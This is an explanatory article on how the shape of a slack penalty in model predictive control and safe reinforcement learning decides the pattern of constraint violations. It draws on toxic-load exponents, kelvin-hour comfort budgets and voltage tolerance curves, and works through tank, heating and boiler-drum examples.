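# How the shape of a slack penalty decides the pattern of constraint violations

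## Softened constraints and how a violation is measured

A constraint is a condition that any acceptable solution has to meet, such as keeping a room at 20 °C or warmer, preventing a tank from overflowing, or keeping a robot arm clear of a wall. A soft constraint is a limit that a controller may exceed, with a penalty that the designer adds to what the controller is minimizing. Soft constraints are common in chemical plants, building heating and robotics, and similar limits are used in training AI agents. The designer has to choose how large the penalty is and how it grows as a violation gets deeper or lasts longer. Different forms of growth can lead to different patterns of violation.

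Some limits cannot be softened. *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC* (Afonso and Galvão) separates physical constraints from operating constraints. Physical constraints follow from how the equipment works. For example, a valve cannot open beyond 100%, whatever the penalty. The plant's operator sets the operating constraints, such as the range of reactor temperatures that favours the most profitable reaction, and these are usually tighter. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) notes that limits on a system's state can also be hard when they mark the edge of safe operation. The remaining limits are candidates for softening, because in practice the plant can tolerate brief violations.

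### When no plan satisfies every limit

Much of the theory of soft constraints comes from model predictive control (MPC), which *A brief introduction to Model Predictive Control* (Hovd, 2004) described as the most popular advanced control technology in the chemical processing industries. An MPC controller contains a model of the system it runs. At each time step it takes the latest measurements, predicts how the system would respond to different sequences of actions over some future horizon, and finds the sequence that minimizes a cost function. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation. For example, a heating controller might plan the next twelve hours from a weather forecast, run the first hour of that plan, then read the thermometer and make a new plan. This repetition lets the controller react to events that its model did not predict (Frison,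 De Schutter and Diehl, 2023, *Model predictive control for renewable energy systems*).

The controller's optimization problem is infeasible if no choice of the free variables satisfies all the constraints at once. Hovd gives two ordinary ways this can happen. A large disturbance may arrive while the plant is running close to a limit, or the plant may be starting up, far from its intended operating point and already outside some limits. Afonso and Galvão also list noise, faults and mismatch between the model and the plant as causes.

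In one of their simulations, a vehicle that moves without friction has to stay within 0.5 units of the origin but starts at 1.5, and its acceleration cannot exceed 0.01 units per time step squared. Even under full thrust towards the origin, ignoring the separate limit on its speed, it is still at 0.52 after 14 steps. Every possible plan therefore violates the position limit for at least the first 14 steps, and a better optimizer could not prevent this.

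Constraints that are reasonable individually can also be infeasible in combination. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot backed into a corner while an obstacle moves towards it. The robot is supposed to stay inside two walls and avoid the obstacle, but it cannot do both.

A solver that correctly reports "infeasible" leaves the controller with no control input to send, so the plant needs an auxiliary controller to take over, as *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes. Robots have little time for this handover, since Morton and colleagues put the typical rate for real-time robot control at 1,000 calculations a second.

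Hovd lists three remedies. The controller can drop the problematic limits for the first part of the horizon, which is simple but may allow needlessly large violations, and it is not obvious how long that part should be. It can first solve a separate problem to find how far the limits have to move. Or it can keep the limits and penalize violations, which slack variables make possible.

### Slack variables and the softened problem

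A slack variable is a non-negative number that measures the excess over a limit. Let x stand for everything the optimizer works with, that is, the planned actions and the states they lead to. Let g(x) be the amount by which x goes over the limit, so that g(x) is negative when there is room to spare. The hard constraint is g(x) ≤ 0. The softened problem is:

minimize f(x) + P(s), subject to g(x) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

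Here f is the task objective, such as a heating bill; s is the slack; and P is the penalty, which is zero when s is zero and rises with s. The softened limit can no longer make the problem infeasible, since a large enough s satisfies it for any x. A plan that violates the original limit is now allowed but incurs a penalty.

The constraints allow s to be larger than necessary, but a larger s increases the penalty without any benefit. The best solution therefore has s = max(0, g(x)), which equals g(x) when the limit is exceeded and zero otherwise. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) works this out for a chemical reactor in which the product concentration should stay at or below 2.4 moles per litre. A predicted concentration of 2.5 gives a slack of 0.1, and one of 2.3 gives zero. For a lower limit, the signs are reversed. If a room should be at 20 °C or above, g(x) is 20 minus the temperature, so a prediction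 of 18.5 °C gives a slack of 1.5 and a prediction of 21 °C gives zero.

A plan covers many time steps, and each limit usually gets its own slack at each step, so s is a list of numbers. Steps can also share a slack. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses one slack for each measured output, which widens that output's limits by the same amount at every step of the horizon. This slack has to cover the worst step, so it measures only the largest excess.

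Morton and colleagues soften every inequality in their robot controllers but keep the equations of motion as hard constraints, because a plan that violated them would pair torques with accelerations that the torques cannot produce. In the corner example, the weights on the softened limits then determine which limit the best plan violates. If leaving the workspace is penalized more heavily than hitting the obstacle, the robot hits the obstacle; if the weights are reversed, it leaves the workspace.

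Slacks can also reveal infeasibility. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025) considers a two-level scheme in which an upper controller sends targets to a lower one, and it sums the lower controller's slacks over the horizon. The sum is positive if the hard-constrained problem has no solution from the starting state.

All of these schemes penalize predicted violations, but the real system may not behave as predicted. *GP--RL--MPC* states that soft constraints on predictions that leave out disturbances do not guarantee that the disturbed plant will stay within its limits.

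### Unavoidable and chosen violations

Suppose the room has cooled to 17 °C and the heater can raise it by at most 1.5 degrees an hour. The fastest recovery goes through 18.5 °C and reaches 20 °C after two hours, which leaves a shortfall of 1.5 degrees at the end of the first hour and none afterwards. That violation is unavoidable: no action available to the controller could prevent it. (An hour of heating earlier in the day might have, but that option has gone.)

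If the controller heats more gently to save money and the room passes through 18 and 19 °C before it reaches 20, the shortfalls are 2, 1 and 0 degrees. They total 3 degrees, compared with 1.5 for the fastest recovery. The extra 1.5 degrees are a chosen violation, which the controller could have avoided but allowed because it improved the rest of the objective.

Chosen violations can occur without an emergency. If letting a warm room cool to 19 °C for an hour saves 40 cents, and the penalty is 30 cents for each degree below the limit, the optimizer will let it cool. At 50 cents it will not. Frison and colleagues warn that weights set too low may let the algorithm settle on a "cheaper" solution that breaks the constraints. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer meant the limit to do. Zieglmeier and colleagues see a use for smaller weights when predictions are poor, since a controller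 that allows violations sooner is less conservative. That seems reasonable for a comfort limit. If the designer meant the limit to hold whenever possible, a chosen violation is a sign that the penalty is too low.

A penalty is exact if, with a large enough finite weight, it allows no violation whenever all the limits can be met. As Zeilinger and colleagues put it, a controller with such a weight behaves as it would under hard limits for as long as it can enforce them.

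### Rewards and safety costs in learned agents

Reinforcement learning instead produces a controller by adjusting it through experience. The controller is called an agent, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent observes the state of its environment, its policy selects an action, and the agent receives a reward and a cost before the environment moves to its next state. The reward measures progress on the task. The cost, here called the safety cost, is a separate number that penalises unsafe behaviour. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected safety cost stays under a threshold. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, that cost is the sum of the individual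 costs over an episode, which is one complete run of the task.

The safety cost serves much the same purpose as a penalty on slack, but a softened constraint in MPC penalizes each violation, while a threshold on safety cost limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. A threshold of zero rules out any violation that incurs safety cost, and any higher threshold permits some. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes between limits that hold in expectation, with a given probability and in every state, which are very different guarantees.

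### Five measures of the same violation

Both the penalty and the budget require reducing a history of violations to a number. A record lists the amount by which a limit was violated at each time step, with zero wherever the limit held. The records below might come from two heating controllers, each observed for three hours. The first let the room fall 3 degrees below the limit for one hour. The second let it fall 1 degree below for two hours and half a degree below for the third.

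| Measure | What it is | (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | The largest violation | 3 | 1 |
| Duration | The number of steps over the limit | 1 | 3 |
| Total violation | The sum of the violations | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sum of squares | The sum of the squared violations | 9 | 2.25 |
| Longest unbroken run | The most consecutive steps over the limit | 1 | 3 |

By peak, total violation and sum of squares, the first controller did worse. By duration and longest run, the second did.

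The measures that agree here can disagree on other records. If the second record went on for one more hour at 1 degree, its total would rise to 3.5 and exceed the first record's 3, but its sum of squares would be 3.25, far below the first record's 9. Squaring gives more weight to deep violations, so one violation of 3 degrees counts as much as nine violations of 1 degree. Duration and longest run also differ when violations are scattered. The record (1, 0, 1) has a duration of 2 and a longest run of 1, and this difference matters if the thing at risk can recover between violations.

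Each measure misses some differences between violations. Peak is the same for one bad hour and for a week of equally bad hours. Duration counts a shortfall of a hundredth of a degree as heavily as one of 3 degrees, so a system that hovers at its limit can have a very long duration and a negligible total. Total violation, which is the area beyond the limit on a graph, is the same for a short deep breach and a long shallow one of equal area. Duration, total and sum of squares also depend on the length of a time step, so a controller that samples every half hour will appear to do about twice as badly as one that samples hourly, unless the designer multiplies by the length of the step.

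When there are several limits, the excesses come in different units, such as degrees and moles per litre, and need weights before they can be added meaningfully. Afonso and Galvão suggest starting with Bryson's rule, a rule of thumb that sets the weights so that each variable's weight times its permitted range is about the same. They would then make the weights on slacks about ten times larger, so that the controller stays within its limits when it can.

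A designer can also build the measure into the constraint itself. *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation* (Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues, 2013) limits the time average of a loss function that the designer chooses, and the average can give less weight to older violations. If the loss is 1 for any violation, the unweighted average is the share of time in violation, which is a third for the first heating record and all of it for the second. If the loss equals the size of the violation, the averages are 1 degree and about 0.83. A cap of 0.9 would therefore reject the second controller under the first loss function and the first controller under the second. Deciding which result is right requires a judgement about how a cold room affects the people or things inside it.

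## Deciding which violations do the least harm

Before choosing a penalty, a designer needs to know how harm grows with the size and duration of a violation. Suppose a fault forces a controller to exceed a limit either by 4 units for 10 minutes or by 1 unit for 40 minutes. The better option depends on what the excess does to the people or equipment exposed to it. Toxicologists, building engineers and makers of computer equipment have each had to answer this question for their own field, and their answers differ.

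### One family of measures

Most of the measures introduced so far fit a single formula. Let v be the size of the violation at a time step. Choose a power p, raise each violation to that power, multiply by the length of the step, and add up the steps on which the limit is exceeded:

H = sum of (v^p × length of step)

For the two options above, the formula gives:

| p | 10 minutes at level 4 | 40 minutes at level 1 |
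|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 |
| 3 | 640 | 40 |

At p = 0, every minute over the limit counts the same, so H is the duration. At p = 1, H is the total violation, and at p = 2 it is the sum of squares. As p grows, the largest violation dominates the sum, and the p-th root of H approaches the peak, which is 4 for the short option and 1 for the long one. No value of p makes H measure the longest unbroken run, because shuffling the steps doesn't change H.

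The power p sets how much a violation's size matters relative to its duration. Doubling the size does as much harm as making the violation last 2^p times as long. One minute at level 4 is therefore as bad as 4 minutes at level 1 if p is 1, and as bad as 16 minutes if p is 2.

A designer rarely needs an exact value of p. In the previous section, one heating record had a single hour 3 degrees too cold, and the other had shortfalls of 1, 1 and 0.5 degrees. Their ranking reverses at a p of about 0.85, so a designer who is confident that p is at least 1 can prefer the longer, milder shortfall.

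### Toxic gases

Toxicology has the best measurements. According to the National Research Council's *Derivation of AEGL Values* (2001), a US manual for setting emergency exposure limits, Fritz Haber found in experiments with cats that a gas was equally lethal whenever concentration multiplied by exposure time was the same. This relationship, known as Haber's rule, corresponds to p = 1. It holds if the body repairs none of the damage during the exposure, which the Council says is generally not the case for acute poisoning.

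Ten Berge, Zwart and Appelman (1986), in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases*, reanalyzed the raw data from earlier animal studies that had varied both concentration and time. The simple product of concentration and time often predicted deaths poorly, but concentration raised to a power n, multiplied by time, often predicted them very well. For the roughly 20 chemicals they examined, n ranged from 0.8 to 3.5.

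Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses this law to advise on building near chemical sites. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* lists exposures that would each severely distress almost everyone in an area and might kill the most susceptible. For methyl isocyanate, with n = 1, these include 150 parts per million (ppm) for 5 minutes and 6 ppm for 120 minutes. For sulphur dioxide, with n = 2, they include 965 ppm for 5 minutes and 197 ppm for 120 minutes. Making the exposure 24 times longer therefore cuts the harmful concentration by a factor of 25 for methyl isocyanate, but only by a factor of about 5 for sulphur dioxide.

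For other gases, harm rises more steeply with concentration. HSE gives the exponent n as 2 for chlorine and ammonia, 4 for hydrogen sulphide and 8 for carbon dioxide. With n = 8, doubling the concentration does as much harm as breathing the gas for 256 times as long, so the harm depends almost entirely on the peak concentration.

These exponents are somewhat uncertain because HSE derives them mostly from small animal studies and sets n to 1 when it has no data to fit. Most substances in its table have an n of 1, and many of those values may be defaults rather than estimates from data.

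The power n can also fall below 1. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) reports a fitted n of 0.8 for dogs exposed to dimethylhydrazine. The concentration that killed half of them was 22,300 ppm over 5 minutes and 981 ppm over an hour. The dose, concentration multiplied by time, was about half as large for the hour-long exposure, so each unit of gas was more deadly when the dose was spread over a longer time.

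Applying these exponents to slacks can mislead, because the toxic-load law raises the whole concentration to the power, while a slack measures only the part above the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 ppm and n is 2. Over 40 minutes, a controller can allow either 10 minutes at 14 ppm and 30 minutes at the limit, or all 40 minutes at 11 ppm. The squared slacks, summed over the minutes, are 160 and 40, but the toxic loads are nearly equal, at 4,960 and 4,840.

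Squaring the slack is right only if concentrations up to the limit do no harm. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* gives a version of the law for that case, which applies the power to the excess over a threshold concentration. If harm starts well below the operating limit, the designer should measure the excess from the concentration where harm starts.

### Discomfort in kelvin-hours

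Building engineers usually multiply how far the temperature is outside the comfort range by how long it stays there. A room that is 2 degrees too cold for three hours and a room that is 6 degrees too cold for one hour both accumulate 6 kelvin-hours. IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, which defines the scores for BOPTEST, a widely used set of simulated buildings, measures thermal discomfort this way. *Assessing the severity of thermal discomfort in a building* explains that France's building rules do the same for summer heat, adding up the degrees above a fixed threshold hour by hour.

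The evidence for p = 1 is weaker for thermal comfort than for toxicology. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, chose kelvin-hours for practical reasons. The share of time outside the comfort band ignores how far the temperature strays from it, and indices that predict how people feel require further assumptions about the occupants and their surroundings. Kelvin-hours require only temperature measurements over time. None of these sources shows that one hour at 6 degrees outside the comfort band is as unpleasant as three hours at 2 degrees outside it.

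This matters when a building's owner sets a budget for violations. In Shi and Jones's controller, the user specifies an average number of kelvin-hours per time step. One of their settings, 0.005 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, allows 0.48 kelvin-hours a day. Half a degree too cold for about an hour would use that up, and so would nearly 2 degrees too cold for a quarter of an hour. If the occupants would mind one of these much more than the other, the budget needs a second limit.

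Choosing a measure of violation also doesn't settle how much the designer should give up to reduce it. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, gave controllers of a simulated house in Brussels a fixed penalty per kelvin-hour of violation. As they raised that penalty, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour grew about a hundredfold. The shape of the penalty determines how heavily violations count relative to one another, and its weight determines how much energy the controller will use to prevent them.

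### Voltage and other limits on size and length together

Computers tolerate large voltage errors if these are short enough. The Information Technology Industry Council's *ITI (CBEMA) Curve Application Note* (2022) describes what most equipment on a 120-volt supply can typically take without interruption:

| Voltage, as a share of nominal | Longest tolerated duration |
|---|---|
| 90% to 110% | Indefinite |
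| Sag to 80% | 10 seconds |
| Sag to 70% | 0.5 seconds |
| Complete loss | 0.02 seconds |

The total violation, measured as the area between nominal and actual voltage over time, would be a poor guide here. A 20% sag for 10 seconds has an area of 200 percent-seconds, and a complete loss for 0.02 seconds has an area of only 2. The equipment can tolerate either, but it could not be expected to ride through a complete loss lasting 2 seconds, which has the same area as the 20% sag.

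No other single power fits much better, because a curve through the 10-second and half-second points needs a p of about 7.4 and one through the half-second and 0.02-second points needs about 2.7. It is simpler to use the limits directly, with a maximum duration for each depth.

The durations in the note apply to single events, with enough time between them for the equipment to return to equilibrium, so a designer would limit the length of each unbroken violation rather than the day's total. High and low voltage also need separate slacks with separate weights, because a surge outside the envelope may damage the equipment, while too little voltage may stop it but should not damage it.

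Heat alerts also depend on both how extreme the heat is and how many consecutive days it lasts. The system for Belo Horizonte, Brazil, in *Definition of mortality-associated thermal markers for an extreme heat alert system* requires three consecutive days for its mild, moderate and severe heatwave levels, but only two for the most extreme level, above 35.8 °C.

### Harm that ignores size or length

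With a sharp threshold, any excess can be equally bad. If a voltage sag makes a computer restart, a slightly deeper sag of the same length would have done no more harm. Some building standards treat heat this way too. The Scottish Government's *Building regulations* research on overheating in new homes describes a test that allows living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms to be 1 °C or more above a comfort temperature for at most 3% of occupied summer hours, and that counts an hour 1 °C over the same as an hour 6 °C over.

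When every step over the limit is equally bad, p is 0 and the least harmful plan has the fewest steps in violation, even if those violations are large. Because this count treats a trivial excess the same as a large one, it makes sense to count only steps that exceed the limit by more than some margin, such as the 1 °C in the Scottish test.

In a collision, by contrast, the first crossing may do nearly all the harm. If a robot arm must not touch a wall, the designer should therefore keep the limit hard wherever a feasible plan exists. If contact is unavoidable, no penalty on the arm's position can prevent it, whatever the penalty's shape, so the designer should penalize whatever makes the contact worse, such as the speed of impact.

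When harm depends on the size of a violation but not on how long it lasts, the peak is the right measure. The National Research Council notes that some irritants sting the eyes or nose once they pass a certain concentration, and that longer exposure does not strengthen the response. In such cases, its committee may set the same limit for 10 minutes as for 8 hours.

### When the harm is unknown

When nobody has measured a chemical's exponent, the Council's committee also extrapolates with n = 1 or n = 3, whichever gives the stricter limit, because about 90% of the fitted exponents lie between those values. Suppose experiments show that people can safely breathe 100 ppm of a gas for one hour. For an eight-hour limit, n = 1 gives 12.5 ppm and n = 3 gives 50 ppm, so the committee would start from n = 1. For a ten-minute limit, n = 1 gives 600 ppm and n = 3 gives about 182 ppm, so it would start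 from n = 3. It then checks the result against any other data.

Always assuming p = 1 when data are missing is therefore cautious when a designer extrapolates from a short test to a long exposure, but lax when extrapolating from a long test to a short exposure.

A designer of a controller can do something similar by scoring the candidate violations at both ends of a plausible range. If the same option wins at both ends, the exact power hardly matters. (Between two violations of constant size the ranking can reverse only once as p rises, so two checks are enough; irregular records need a few values in between.)

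If the two ends of the range for p favour different violations, it helps to compare how much harm each wrong choice would do. For example, 10 minutes at level 4 has a harm of 40 at p = 1 and 640 at p = 3, while 60 minutes at level 1 has a harm of 60 at both. Choosing the long, mild violation when p is 1 does one and a half times as much harm as necessary, but choosing the short, deep one when p is 3 does more than ten times as much. Without better evidence, the mild violation is the safer choice. The range has to suit the case, however, and a range of 1 to 3 taken from gases would be wrong for equipment that trips at any excess.

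### When two measures matter

Official standards often avoid the choice by using two measures at once. The ventilation guidance for English schools, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) published as evidence, limits carbon dioxide in mechanically ventilated classrooms to a daily average below 1,000 ppm. Under the same guidance, the level should not exceed 1,500 ppm for more than 20 consecutive minutes a day.

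A day can meet either limit and still break the other. A classroom that spends four and a half hours at 800 ppm and half an hour at 1,600 ppm has an acceptable average of 880 ppm but breaks the 20-minute rule. A classroom at a steady 1,100 ppm stays well below 1,500 ppm but exceeds the limit on the average.

According to IES's *Adaptive Comfort Criteria*, overheating rules for buildings in the UK and Europe limit the number of hot hours, the daily severity of overheating and the maximum temperature. A room is classed as overheating if it exceeds any two of these limits.

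The easiest way for a controller to handle two measures of violation is to cap the one with a known tolerance and penalize the other. A heating controller might penalize each kelvin-hour below 20 °C and treat 16 °C as a much firmer limit. Adding two penalties together also works, but the designer then has to choose how many kelvin-hours count as much as one degree of peak violation, and that number is often harder to justify than a cap.

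### From harm to penalty

The penalty need not have the same shape as the measure of harm. Shi and Jones budget comfort in kelvin-hours but square the slack inside their optimizer. They correct for the mismatch by comparing the measured kelvin-hours with the budget at every step and adjusting the temperature limits. Without such a correction, it is natural to start with a penalty that has the same shape as the measure of harm, although the plant's behaviour may limit what any penalty can change.

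| Kind of harm | Measure | Candidate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up in proportion to size and time, as with methyl isocyanate or kelvin-hours | Total violation | Linear |
| Grows faster than size, as with chlorine | Sum of squares | Squared |
| Grows very steeply with size, as with carbon dioxide | Sum of a high power, close to the peak | Peak, or a higher power |
| Depends on size but not length, as with some irritants | Peak | Peak |
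| Equal for every step over the limit | Duration | Minimum-duration scheme, or an indicator cost for a learned agent |
| Builds up unless the system can recover, as with voltage sags | Longest unbroken run at each size | A separate cap on run length for each size |
| Done by the first crossing, as in a collision | Whether any violation occurs | Hard limit where feasible, otherwise an exact penalty |
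| Two distinct harms, as in classroom air | One measure for each | A penalty on one and a cap on the other |
| Unknown | Several powers across a plausible range | The one whose worst error does least harm |

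## When the shape matters, shown on one example under four penalties

The shape of a penalty matters when reducing one violation increases another, or when a violation saves money or effort. It makes no difference when a single plan gives the smallest possible violation at every step. A designer can find out which case applies before tuning anything.

### When every penalty picks the same plan

Suppose the level in a tank is 3 and should be at most 1. A pump can remove up to 0.5 units at each step, and running it costs nothing. If x(t) is the level at step t and u(t) is the amount removed, then:

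x(t+1) = x(t) − u(t), with u(t) between 0 and 0.5

At full power, the pump lowers the level to 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, so the violations are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. No plan can have a smaller violation at any step, because the pump can remove at most 0.5t units in t steps. If the pump runs at half power for the first step and at full power after that, the violations are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The peak rises from 1.5 to 1.75, the duration from 3 steps to 4, the total from 3 to 4 and the sum of squares from 3.5 to 5.25.

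Any penalty that increases with the violation at each step therefore selects full power, including the linear penalty, the squared penalty and those with higher exponents. A minimum-duration scheme also selects full power, because the level can reach 1 by the fourth step only if the pump never slows down. The weight doesn't matter here because the objective doesn't penalize pumping, so weights of 1 and 1,000 give the same plan.

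The peak penalty is a partial exception. No plan can reduce the largest violation below 1.5, which occurs at the first step. Full power achieves this minimum, but so does running the pump for one step and then switching it off, which leaves the level 1.5 units too high indefinitely. A designer can break such ties by adding a small linear penalty.

The cold room described earlier behaves like the tank as long as heating is free, because heating at full power leaves the smallest shortfall in every hour.

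### When a violation saves money

When heating costs money, different penalties can lead to different plans. Suppose energy is more expensive in the second of three hours. Letting the room fall one degree below its limit saves 30 cents in the first hour, 60 cents in the second and 30 cents in the third. The owner will not accept more than 3 degrees below the limit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the temperature in one hour does not affect the next.

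A linear penalty of 50 cents per degree outweighs the saving in the first and third hours but not in the second. In the second hour, the controller therefore lets the room get as cold as the owner allows, and the violations are (0, 3, 0).

With a squared penalty of 20 cents, a violation of s degrees in the second hour saves 60s cents and costs 20s² cents. The net saving is largest at s = 1.5. In each of the other two hours it is largest at s = 0.75, so the violations are (0.75, 1.5, 0.75). The total is 3 degrees under both penalties, but the squared penalty spreads it over all three hours.

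A peak penalty of 50 cents per degree charges only for the coldest hour. Lowering the temperature by one degree in all three hours saves 120 cents and adds 50 cents in penalty, so the controller chooses (3, 3, 3). A minimum-duration scheme allows no violation, because none is necessary.

These are all chosen violations, and a higher weight doesn't always remove them. The linear penalty prevents them once it exceeds 60 cents per degree, and the peak penalty once it exceeds 120. Raising the squared penalty tenfold, to 200 cents, only shrinks them to (0.075, 0.15, 0.075). In *Practical Issues*, a chapter of lecture slides on MPC, Morari, Borrelli and colleagues (2019) show that a linear penalty is exact if its weight is large enough, but a purely squared penalty is not exact at any weight.

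### When one violation trades against another

The penalty's shape can matter even when control isn't penalized, because reducing the violation of one limit may increase the violation of another. In Afonso and Galvão's simulation, the frictionless vehicle has to get from 1.5 to within 0.5 of the origin and also has a speed limit of 0.1.

After ten steps of full thrust, the vehicle is at 1.0 and moving at the speed limit. If it then coasts, it reaches 0.5 at step 15, and its position violations over steps 11 to 14 add up to 1. If it keeps thrusting until step 14, it still doesn't get inside the position limit until step 15. Its position violations add up to only 0.85, but its speed rises above the limit to 0.14. Which plan is better depends on how the penalty weighs position against speed. In the simulation, a minimal-time method satisfied all the limits sooner than a squared penalty with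 a weight of 10 on position and 20 on speed.

In some plants, reducing the violation of a limit at one time increases the violation of the same limit at another. In a steam boiler, for example, a controller keeps the water level in a drum of boiling water within limits by adjusting the flow of feedwater. When the level is too low, the controller adds water. Control Engineering's *Inverse response is deceptive* explains that if this water is cold enough, it cools the contents of the drum and collapses the froth of steam bubbles, so the level drops further before it starts to rise. The drop looks larger still if the sensor treats the top of the froth as the water level.

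This initial movement in the wrong direction is called an inverse response. Control theorists call a process that behaves this way "non-minimum phase", and boiler engineers call the effect "shrink-swell". Control Global's *Taming the Shrink-Swell Dragon* notes that the effect is worse at low power, when the feedwater is much colder than the steam. Inverse responses also occur outside boilers, for example in waste incinerators, where the temperature can first move the wrong way when operators change how fast they load waste.

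The initial drop comes from the physics of the drum, so a better optimizer cannot remove it. But if the controller's model includes the drop, the optimizer can weigh it against the later recovery. Pellegrinetti and Bentsman built such a boiler model from physical laws and plant data, for controller design, in *Nonlinear Control Oriented Boiler Modeling* (1996).

### Six steps under four penalties

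Suppose the drum's level is 2 units below its lower limit and will stay there for the next six steps unless the controller adds feedwater. Let u be the size of the correction, from 0 to 2. It makes the violation u units larger in the first step and u units smaller in each of the next five:

(2 + u, 2 − u, 2 − u, 2 − u, 2 − u, 2 − u)

A real drum is harder to control than this simplified one. O'Reilly's *M9.1. Background* notes that a step increase in feedwater produces a ramp in the level as well as an inverse response, so a real controller would also have to cut the feedwater back later. The simplified version has only one decision, u, and using feedwater adds nothing to the objective. No value of u avoids a violation, so the penalty can only affect how large the violations are and when they occur.

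Under the **linear penalty**, the total violation is (2 + u) + 5(2 − u) = 12 − 4u. Each unit of correction adds 1 in the first step and removes 5 later, so the total falls as u rises. The best choice is the largest one, u = 2.

**Squared penalty.** The sum of squares is (2 + u)² + 5(2 − u)² = 24 − 16u + 6u². Its slope is −16 + 12u, so the minimum is at u = 4/3. Beyond that point, increasing the first violation adds more to the penalty than reducing the five later ones removes, because those are already small.

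**Peak penalty.** The first violation is the largest for any u above zero, so the peak is 2 + u. The peak is smallest at u = 0, so the controller makes no correction.

**Minimum duration.** For any u below 2, the level is too low in all six steps. At u = 2, it is too low only in the first step, so this scheme makes the full correction.

| Scheme | u | Violations | Peak | Duration | Total | Sum of squares |
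|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Squared | 4/3 | 3.33, then 0.67 five times | 3.33 | 6 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| Peak | 0 | 2, six times | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Minimum duration | 2 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared penalty gives a compromise on peak and total violation, but not on duration. Its plan violates the constraint at all six steps, just as it would be violated if the controller did nothing.

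Higher powers move the plan closer to the one the peak penalty gives. For a power p above 1, the best u satisfies ((2 + u)/(2 − u))^(p − 1) = 5. With p = 3, the first violation is 2.76 and the next five are 1.24 each. With p = 8, the first is 2.23 and the next five are 1.77 each, which is close to making no correction.

The best plan depends on the boiler. Suppose a safety system shuts the boiler down if the level falls more than 3 units below the limit. The linear, squared and minimum-duration plans would all trigger a shutdown. If the designer adds a hard cap of 3 units, u can be at most 1, and the linear and squared penalties both produce (3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The minimum-duration scheme then ranks all plans under the cap equally, since each is in violation for all six steps. If there is no shutdown threshold and each step below the limit does equal harm, the full correction is best.

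### How long the benefit lasts

The result also depends on n, the number of later steps that benefit from the correction, which was 5 above. Under the linear penalty, the full correction is optimal whenever n is greater than 1. Under the squared penalty, the optimal correction is u = 2(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for n = 2, 4/3 for n = 5 and 1.8 for n = 19. As n grows, u approaches 2 but never reaches it. Under the peak penalty, no correction is optimal, however large n is.

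If the controller's horizon covers only the first step, it predicts the drop but not the recovery, and it chooses u = 0 under the linear, squared and peak penalties alike. At the next step it solves the same problem again and makes the same choice, so it may postpone the correction indefinitely. The designer should therefore make sure the horizon extends well past the initial drop before comparing penalties. The weights can also vary over the horizon. Hovd and Braatz (2004) found in *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* that this improves control of plants with inverse response.

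### When the linear and minimum-duration plans differ

The linear penalty and the minimum-duration scheme produced the same plan for the drum, but for different reasons. The linear penalty led to the full correction because each unit of correction removed more violation than it added. The minimum-duration scheme led to the full correction because this brought five steps back within the limit, and the plan would have been the same however large the first violation became.

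A two-step example separates them. Suppose each unit of correction adds 1.5 units to the first violation and removes 1 from the second:

(2 + 1.5u, 2 − u), with u between 0 and 2

The total violation is now 4 + 0.5u, which rises with u, so the linear penalty makes no correction and leaves the violations at (2, 2). The minimum-duration scheme still gives u = 2, the only value that brings the second step within the limit. The resulting violations of (5, 0) last one step less, but the peak rises from 2 to 5 and the total from 4 to 5.

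Here the squared penalty gives the same result as the linear one, because the sum of squares, 8 + 2u + 3.25u², is smallest at u = 0. The peak penalty also gives no correction, so the minimum-duration scheme is the only one of the four that produces the deeper violation.

In a more extreme plant, where each unit of correction added 10 units to the first violation instead of 1.5, the minimum-duration scheme would choose (22, 0) over (2, 2). This could be right if any excess stops production and a larger one does no further damage, but for most limits it would be a bad choice. Zeilinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about dropping limits for part of the horizon, because the designer then cannot tune the size of the violations.

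### A test to run before tuning

To see whether a plant has this kind of trade-off, a designer can leave out the task objective and solve the control problem twice, once for the smallest peak violation and once for the shortest duration. For the peak, all the steps share one slack, which the optimizer minimizes. With a linear model this is a linear program, which solvers handle very efficiently, as Hovd notes. For the duration, the designer looks for the plan with the fewest steps in violation.

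Several plans may have the same smallest peak, as in the tank example, and the solver may return a needlessly slow one. To avoid this, the designer can cap the peak at its minimum and then find the shortest duration possible under that cap. The three examples give these results:

| Example | Smallest peak, then shortest duration | Shortest duration, then smallest peak |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Peak 1.5, duration 3 | Peak 1.5, duration 3 |
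| Drum, six steps | Peak 2, duration 6 | Peak 4, duration 1 |
| Two steps | Peak 2, duration 2 | Peak 5, duration 1 |

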